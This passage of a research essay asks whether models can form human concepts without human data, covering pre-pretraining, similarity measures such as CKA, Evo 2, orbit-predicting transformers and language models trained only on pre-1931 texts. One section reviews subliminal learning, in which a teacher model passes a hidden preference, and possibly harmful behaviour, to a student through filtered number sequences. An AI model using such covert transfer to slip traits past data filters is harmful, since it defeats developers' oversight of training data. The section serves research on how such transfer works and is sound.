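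In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on a wider range of data, including artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences and random numbers, and then on Chinese, Dutch and English text. Music and grammars lowered prediction error most, and the best models needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens to match the baseline. But the gains did not carry over reliably to language tests, and starting with English Wikipedia worked much better than any of the alternatives. Even random numbers helped slightly. Since they contain no structure to learn, this supports the suspicion that some of the benefit comes from better starting weights.

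Generated sequences can also carry human structure from their source. The artificial grammars took their rules from a collection of English sentences that people had analysed by hand, and people composed the piano music. A model trained on either is therefore exposed to human structure before it is trained on any text. Random cellular automata contain much less human structure, and the results with them suggest that general skills can develop without language. But pre-pretraining experiments have not shown that a specifically human concept can develop in the same way.

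### When a language model writes the data

Text from a language model is a poor substitute for a source without people, because the model learned human concepts and these influence what it writes. The Claude stories, for example, conveyed emotions without using the emotion words. Even if a developer deleted every passage that hints at a concept, the model's influence might remain.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before the training. The same method could pass on harmful behaviour.

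In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of them. The student never received the instruction about the animal. In one setting, wolves appeared in 8.9% of the original model's answers about animals and in 50.4% of the student's.

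A model chooses numbers using the same weights and internal activity that produce its other behaviour. Instructing a teacher model to love owls can therefore slightly change which numbers it tends to choose, even though no number means "owl". A student model that learns to imitate those tendencies may also acquire the internal change that caused them. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activity, and the student learns to behave as if that vector had been added to its own.

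In the original experiments, the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the models had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation can be sketched for a teacher that differs from the student by a small change in weights, d. On a given input, let J describe how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

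s = η JᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. If the two models started with different weights, the same change d can mean something different in each, and the argument no longer applies.

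Later work shows that a shared base model makes a large difference but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from teachers with a preferred animal. They used Pythia, a family of small open models whose versions differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each student, they measured how much the probability of naming the animal rose compared with a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column covers only the students that scored above every control.

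| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

In OLMo, another family of open models, the median transfer was 9.6 points within the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points between different models. Sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage there. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models.

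Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that checks whether each document mentions an animal would not remove any of these sequences.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues got it only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It largely depended on using the same introductory instructions in training and testing. When they removed those instructions in the wolf test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer when training all the weights, but they used a different training procedure and a model with only 160 million parameters. LoRA is therefore not essential,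 although the effect may be harder to produce without it.

Subliminal learning has not been shown to teach a model a new concept, because every student in these experiments already had the concept involved. The students knew what owls and wolves were from human text, and training on number sequences changed only how often they named those animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result to a skill, counting letters, that the student also already had. A model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised the student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

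Ordinary content is probably the more serious problem for research on where concepts come from. A student model whose starting weights differ from its teacher's may pick up little from numbers the teacher generates, but it can learn a great deal from the teacher's stories, explanations and examples. Any human concept it acquires that way is copied or reconstructed at second hand. A researcher who wants generated text without a particular concept therefore has to check both the text and whether the model that wrote it had learned the concept from people.

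## Comparing models trained on different kinds of data

Keeping every human trace of a concept out of the training data is difficult, so some researchers leave the traces in and compare models trained on different kinds of data. A model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text have little human input in common. If both represent apples as similar to pears and unlike fire engines, the cause is probably something they share, such as the structure of the world or the way neural networks learn. But the shared cause may also be people, who took the photographs and wrote the text.

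### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't match up two networks unit by unit, because the 12th unit in one has no particular relation to the 12th unit in the other. They can compare which items each network treats as similar. Nearest-neighbour overlap does this by listing, for every item i, the k items whose activity is closest to it in network A and in network B. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

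overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists. In this invented example, an image model relies partly on colour and a language model does not (n = 6, k = 2).

| Item | Neighbours in image model | Neighbours in language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | tomato, fire engine | tomato, banana | 0.5 |
| Tomato | apple, fire engine | apple, banana | 0.5 |
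| Banana | apple, taxi | apple, tomato | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | bus, tomato | bus, taxi | 0.5 |
| Bus | fire engine, taxi | fire engine, taxi | 1 |
| Taxi | bus, banana | bus, fire engine | 0.5 |

The average overlap is 0.58. Random lists would overlap by k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 here, so this score means little. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance falls to 0.01.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities instead of only the closest neighbours. Let K_ij be the similarity of items i and j in one network and L_ij their similarity in the other, both adjusted so that they average zero. Then

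CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

which is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the real world; in this analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow.

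Their evidence comes mainly from nearest-neighbour overlap. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on many visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than those that performed poorly did. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models.

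The highest overlap was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, followed the same procedure with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, for which chance is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 therefore means that the models share 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance, so the similarity is real but most of the neighbours differ.

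Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some learners make the similarity of two observations a and b approach

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

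where f is the representation and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the descriptions. A learner of either kind would then arrive at the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions correspond less neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence whose meaning is hard to photograph. The same is true of fairness and many other concepts that matter in discussions of human values, so the argument is weakest for them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on images and text align but rejects the Platonic explanation. One of its objections is that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

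### What people contributed to both sides

People chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and other people wrote captions about what they noticed. The Wikipedia test therefore measures agreement on pairs that a person has already matched. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the overlap. They attribute this to the additional information, but more detailed captions also include more of what a person would see in the picture.

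The image models that overlapped most with language models were the CLIP models, which were trained on text as well as images. We learn even less about the world by comparing two language models, because they were probably trained on many of the same web pages. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models converge towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

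A test with colours has a similar problem. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in small photographs, and compared the results with similarities from language models. Both sets of similarities resembled those in CIELAB, the colour space based on human vision that the naming experiments used. But cameras record colour in channels designed for human eyes, so the photographs were not independent of human perception.

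The most informative comparisons are between image models trained without captions or labels and models trained only on text. The two kinds of model can't have copied the same words, though their data still reflect what people find worth recording. Pictures from automatic cameras, paired with readings from other instruments, would reduce this human influence further.

The overlap may also depend on how many items there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison on much larger collections, including one with 15 million image–caption pairs. Each model finds a better match for its item, but the image model and the language model often no longer choose the same one. This counts against the claim that they share a detailed model of reality, but less against the claim that they share concepts, because two models can choose different pictures of dogs from among thousands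 and still both group dogs together.

### Untrained networks can be more alike

A more serious difficulty is that untrained models can score higher than trained ones on measures of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones.

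A high similarity score is therefore not enough to show that two models have learned the same thing. Part of the score can come from the input, as with probe scores, because similarly worded questions probably produce similar activity even in untrained networks. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

Trained models are more alike than the untrained average in some layers and much less alike in others. Elsewhere in the same study, the CKA between trained models is 0.944 in the middle layers, 0.875 in the layers before a probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.

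*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that untrained networks share one arrangement of the items and trained networks share a different one, in both image and language models. Among image models, the overlap between untrained copies of the same architecture averaged 0.83, and the overlap between different families of architecture was about 0.54. The overlap between trained and untrained models was close to zero. If the same is true of the models that Usama and Chang studied, training must have replaced the original arrangement with another one that the models partly share, so the similarity that remains after training is not left over from the random starting weights.

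Other studies comparing trained and untrained networks have mixed results. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that alignment was 30 to 100 times higher among its trained models than among untrained ones, and attributes the difference to learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained image models with untrained versions of their 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared features with one another far more than expected by chance, but they were worse at predicting activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (an average correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for the trained models). Still, the more widely the untrained networks shared a feature, the better it predicted which of several objects people would pick as the odd one out. Some resemblance to human judgments can evidently come from the images and the architecture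 alone.

### Is the measure at fault?

CKA can be high for networks that have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues show that the score expected by chance grows with d/n, the number of units divided by the number of items. This ratio reached 8 in the Platonic comparisons. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more pairs of layers.

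To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model, so that a picture of an apple might go with a caption about a bridge, and recalculate the score 200 times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When the reported score is the best match among many layers, they apply the same selection to the shuffled data.

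Calibration removed most of the evidence from CKA. The correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, and it is probably the best defence of the original idea so far. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the original hypothesis claims one of the strongest forms of agreement on evidence that supports only one of the weakest.

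The problem with CKA doesn't explain why untrained language models are so alike. Usama and Chang compared each question's five nearest neighbours among 800 questions, so chance overlap is 5/799, or about 0.006, but the untrained models reached 0.592. Shuffling would confirm that this similarity is real, but it tests only whether two networks respond to the same items in related ways. An untrained baseline is also necessary to tell whether the similarity came from learning. That baseline should matter less when one model receives a picture and the other a caption, since pixels and letters have little structure in common before training.

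None of these scores can identify a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a pattern of activity occurs for apples and also for some toasters, it might represent apples and sometimes occur in error, or it might represent "apple or toaster of a certain kind". Two networks that shared the pattern could get a high similarity score in either case. Similar activity can also accompany shared mistakes as well as shared knowledge. Usama and Chang found that language models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although the opposite was true for mathematics.

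### Different questions about the same world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided many of these problems by building a small world from the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The models saw only arbitrary codes for the cities, not their coordinates, and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether one lies inside a certain area. Park used seven kinds of question, trained separate models on different kinds, and compared the models' representations of the cities.

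Models trained on one kind of question represented the cities quite differently. Models trained on two or three kinds were much more alike, with a CKA of about 0.85 in several layers, even when they had no kind of question in common. Models trained only on whether two lines cross could not learn the task, and they had almost no similarity to the others. The similarity among the successful models must therefore have come from learning. In a model trained on all seven kinds, the main directions of variation formed a recognisable map of the world.

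Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a theorem that helps to explain this. Let W be the state of the world, X the model's representation of it, C the context and Y the next token. The lowest prediction error that X allows is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows W. The second is the information about the next token that the model loses by treating different states as the same. It is zero only if the model merges no states that would lead to different predictions in the training data. A model that answers only questions about direction can do without some facts about distance, but a model that also answers questions about distance cannot. Adding tasks therefore rules out representations that would have been good enough for one task. The theorem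 describes the best possible predictions, which real training may not reach.

Park's results support the idea that varied tasks lead to similar representations, but all the models had the same architecture. People also chose the cities, the coordinates and the questions, and every question was about geometry. The shared map was not fully general. When Park used only distances to teach the model trained on all seven tasks about 100 invented cities, the model could not use those cities in the other tasks. Teaching it through angles worked much better.

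### The tree of life in a DNA model

Data recorded from nature can be free of human language. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, which evolution produced without any concept of a species. Its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion letters (nucleotides) from over 128,000 genomes, according to AIwire's *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025).

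*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, a 2025 research update from the interpretability company Goodfire, looked inside the model for the evolutionary relationships among more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Closely related species have similar genes, which would produce similar activity in almost any network. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged the model's activity over random 4,000-letter stretches of each genome. They then trained a linear map from this averaged activity to a ten-dimensional space, where the angle between two species should match their evolutionary distance.

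The predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.98. For whole branches of the tree that the researchers left out of training, the correlation was about 0.9. The ten dimensions accounted for around 70% of the variation in the averaged activity, so evolutionary relationships seem to be a large part of what the model represents about a species.

The model may have learned something simpler than a family tree. Goodfire also predicted the activity in those ten dimensions, again with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often each combination of up to four letters occurs in a genome. Related species tend to have similar frequencies. Recognising these frequencies would help Evo 2 predict the next letter without needing to represent common ancestors. Comparisons with a probe trained directly on the frequencies and another trained on an untrained copy of Evo 2 would show how much the trained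 model adds.

*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports a related test in which existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at predicting missing parts of a sequence. A single protein contains much less evidence of a species' characteristic sequence patterns than samples from across its genome.

In the Evo 2 study, people still chose which organisms to sequence and which 120 genes to use for the reference tree. Goodfire also used that tree to train the linear map, so the study could find only relationships that biologists already recognised. The result is evidence of rediscovery only if no names of species or larger groups accompanied the DNA in training. With those reservations, the result suggests that a model can form a classification close to the human one because doing so helps it predict natural data.

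### Good predictions without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets also discovers gravity. The researchers simulated the orbits in 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, so they knew exactly what there was to discover. The 109-million-parameter model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

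The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test they searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

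F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, and by Dalla Riva's theorem, a model can ignore a mass that makes no difference to its predictions without any loss. This could put the model at a disadvantage in this test, so the adjustments by Vafa and colleagues are relevant. In the small test, they rescaled the forces to remove the effect of mass, and in the larger one, they supplied two true forces from each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it didn't find the law either.

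Their results for Othello show a related limit. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, a transformer trained on 20 million games was no more likely than an untrained one to treat them alike on a new task (0.703 and 0.708, where 1 is perfect). It tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all its training required. So although probes can read the board from Othello-GPT, such a model may not rely on the board when it learns something new.

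Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the planets to human choices about the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and added noise during training to make the model more robust. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

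| Positions visible | Best probe for force (R²) | Best probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history, the model represented the ellipses that Kepler described in the 17th century. With only two positions, it represented the forces that Newton later used to explain them. The researchers chose two because they knew that Newton's laws need only the current position and the previous one. This choice also brings the model very close to the answer, since for short time steps

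next position − 2 × current position + previous position ≈ acceleration × (time step)².

A model that accurately predicts the next position from the two before it has nearly calculated the acceleration, and therefore the force per unit mass. Liu and colleagues also used only probes, so they did not show that the model uses the forces.

The longer history gave better predictions, so nothing in the task favoured Newton's concept over Kepler's. Models trained on the same orbits learned different human concepts depending on their design, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict. The original failure also shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without forming the concept people would use to explain the data. So when an ordinary language model applies Newton's law correctly, it more likely learned the law from physics texts than worked it out from descriptions of moving objects.

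## Language models trained only on old texts

Researchers can keep physics texts from supplying an idea by training a language model only on texts written before anyone had the idea. For example, a model trained only on texts from 1930 or earlier cannot have learned to program from a manual. But it still learns a full language from human writing, unlike a network trained on random game moves or simulated orbits.

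The method only works for ideas that appeared at a fairly definite time. People have written about fear, fairness and numbers since antiquity, so no usable corpus is old enough to leave them out. To study these concepts, researchers have to filter texts by topic instead.

### Building a model with a cutoff

The procedure has five steps:

1. Date every document and discard those from after the cutoff.
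2. Remove later additions to the remaining documents, such as modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps.
3. Train a new model from random weights.
4. Test the model on events from before and after the cutoff.
5. Compare it with a modern model of the same size.

The third step is expensive but hard to avoid. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines a cheaper approach, prompting a modern model to act as if it had learned nothing after a certain date. But the later knowledge stays in the model's weights and can still affect its answers.

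In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

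TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. They built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have brought in a modern vocabulary.

### Testing the cutoff

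If the cutoff worked, descriptions of later events should surprise the model. Researchers measure surprise in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the description. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while the surprise of a modern Llama model stayed fairly flat over the centuries.

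Later events may also involve subjects that are harder to predict for any model. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, corrects for this with a modern reference model. Lüshi-1840 has 983 million parameters and learned from 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The test text was a chronicle of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, whose entries run from 1645 to 1911. If h is a model's average surprise per character, the measure is

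[h_old(after) / h_modern(after)] ÷ [h_old(before) / h_modern(before)],

where "before" means events up to 1820 and "after" means events after 1840. The result was 1.326 / 0.958, or 1.38. When Liu put other modern models in the place of Lüshi-1840, the result was always close to 1.

Liu then trained smaller models on corpora with different end dates. Adding later court records to the training text lowered the measure from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' surprise began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start. This is good evidence that missing sources cause the surprise. But the measure did not detect the later material that Liu knew was still in the corpus. Because it averages over thousands of sentences, it can show that most later text is missing but can overlook the few sentences a model needs to learn a definition.

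Luo and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could recall particular events. They gave each model 1,744 event descriptions and asked it to explain each event and give the year. The table counts answers that contained at least one correct detail beyond the description, as judged by a modern language model. All the models in the table had received further training to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (%) | Later events recalled (%) |
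|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The low figures in the last column are only limited evidence against leakage, because these models also fail to recall most events that their corpora probably cover. If a model recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, dividing the last column by the one before it would give the share of later events that had leaked. This gives estimates of 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. Lucky guesses would make these estimates too high, but leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than earlier ones and are harder to recall, which would make the estimates too low.

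### How later text gets in

Some leaks come from misdated texts. TypewriterLM could generate a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could generate a description of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues identified the likely sources as a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The main date in a library's record for a series can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

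The same error would be serious for a test of scientific discovery. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, and its 1920 volume contains the eclipse measurements that supported general relativity. A filter that used the journal's first year would date that volume to 1665 and let it through.

Classical Chinese books are even harder to date, because many digital copies give only a dynasty or no date at all. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model defined "fire-wheel carriage", a 19th-century term for a train, as "what is now called a train". After Liu rebuilt the corpus, the new model's answer was that the carriage got its name from the force of fire.

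For the new corpus, Liu had a language model classify 9,643 books by title, category, length and opening characters. Liu then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors' reigns, modern scholars or publishers. A search for other signs of later text still found at least four whole books that appeared to date from after 1840. One medical classic also contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

talkie's makers admit similar problems. They filtered its corpus with a classifier that looks for telltale phrases, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. It also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but their own examples show that this depends on how well the filtering works.

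Modern ideas can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. talkie first learned this from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Claude then graded its answers and held practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie spoke in lists, like a web article. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words appear in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write the first 1,000 questions and select the question-and-answer pairs. The base model, which has had none of this training, is therefore safer for testing new ideas.

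### Sounding old and lacking later ideas

A model can write in the style of 1880 and still contain information about computers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on old texts with modern models, using 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Most questions specify a setting, such as a history of Indian education written in 1922 by an Indian nationalist.

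In one version, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the authentic answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. The base model of talkie chose the authentic answer in 39.5% of the questions with a missing phrase or sentence, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Since the twins have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, the difference must come mainly from the text they learned from. It could reflect the wording of that text rather than its ideas, because the wording of an answer also affects its probability.

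The order reversed when models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on knowledge and inference, while the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6%. On passages written for a particular setting, they scored 71.4% and 32.9%. A convincing period answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks later ideas. The low scores also suggest that talkie could fail a test of discovery only because it is poor at answering questions.

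### Old ideas applied to new things

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. The models received several Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example.

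In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet. talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the large number of attempts makes one success weak evidence. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 is

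1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

With p = 0.01, this is 63%. A model that copied the example and occasionally changed a symbol could therefore succeed quite often. Ciphers that shift letters, and the idea of reversing them, are also much older than 1930, so talkie applied an old idea in an unfamiliar notation.

A model trained only on old texts can answer questions about modern terms with old ideas that don't fit. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 318-million-parameter classical Chinese model trained on 1.56 billion tokens. The model explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom, cause and effect. Its answer about Bitcoin described the jade that feudal lords presented to the king, and its answer about the internet read like a Qing official's order about manufacturing and naval trials.

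The wording of the questions explains much of this. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence contains the characters for wisdom and ability, and the last character of the Chinese word for Bitcoin, which now means currency, once referred to ceremonial gifts. The model continued from these older meanings without inferring what the new things were. It also used phrases such as "I do not know" less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than to familiar ones (8.3%), probably because officials in classical texts often profess ignorance before giving a confident answer. Researchers therefore can't treat a fluent explanation of a new idea as evidence that the model has formed the concept.

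### The general relativity test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). Researchers would train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of whether a system has the full range of human cognitive abilities, and thought then that success was still a few years away.

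The system could build on existing work. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. Combining these into general relativity would be an extraordinary achievement, and it would count as rediscovery in the sense used here because nobody yet had the theory. But the model would have built the theory from human concepts, so the result would not show that a learner without human physics would arrive at curved spacetime. An English-only corpus would make the test harder, because Einstein published these ideas in German.

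Michael Hla has tried something similar with quantum physics, using GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. The base model was trained on 22 billion tokens and then on physics texts. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was next trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation given off by hot objects, and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

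Even a perfect score would not show that the model made the discovery independently, because someone who knew the later history chose these observations. The prompts therefore already single out the problems that mattered. Physicists in 1900 had to pick those problems out from many other puzzles, most of which turned out to have ordinary explanations.

The training can provide further hints. The method, called REINFORCE, changes the weights after each answer by

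η (r − b) ∇ log P(answer | prompt),

where η is a small positive number, r is the reward, b is a typical reward, and the last part is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. An answer with an above-average reward becomes more probable, whether the model reasoned its way to it or guessed. If the rewards favour explanations that agree with modern physics, the model can gradually learn those explanations without ever reading them. The published version also comes from the point in training where the evaluation score peaked, which tends to make the score look better than it would on new questions.

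The dates of the training texts are also a problem. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model had seen some data from after 1900, which is why the project also built a stricter version. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model underlying the physics reasoning versions had trained on physics texts from before 1905. That model could therefore have copied Max Planck's explanation from 1900, which used packets of energy to account for the radiation of hot objects.

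The project's sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and on light as particles. This makes it useful for testing whether a model can rediscover those ideas, but its corpus includes Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which already contained much of the mathematics of special relativity.

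A fairer test would use the base model, mix the crucial observations with unimportant ones, and give no reward for the known answer. It would also require a prediction that the model could not have read. For general relativity, the bending of starlight would work well. The 1915 theory predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), twice the value implied by the argument in Einstein's 1911 paper. Deriving the larger value would be much better evidence than remarking that gravity might curve space. Matching Mercury's orbit would be less convincing, because astronomers had already measured its deviation from Newton's prediction and a model could adjust its formula to fit.

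### Reasons a model might fail

A model trained only on old texts may fail to rediscover an idea even if those texts contain enough to reach it, because such models have other disadvantages. Software has to transcribe the scanned pages, and it makes many errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

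talkie's modern twin doesn't correct for this, since it learned from clean web text on different subjects. A second twin trained on web text with simulated scanning errors would help show how much of the gap comes from poor transcription.

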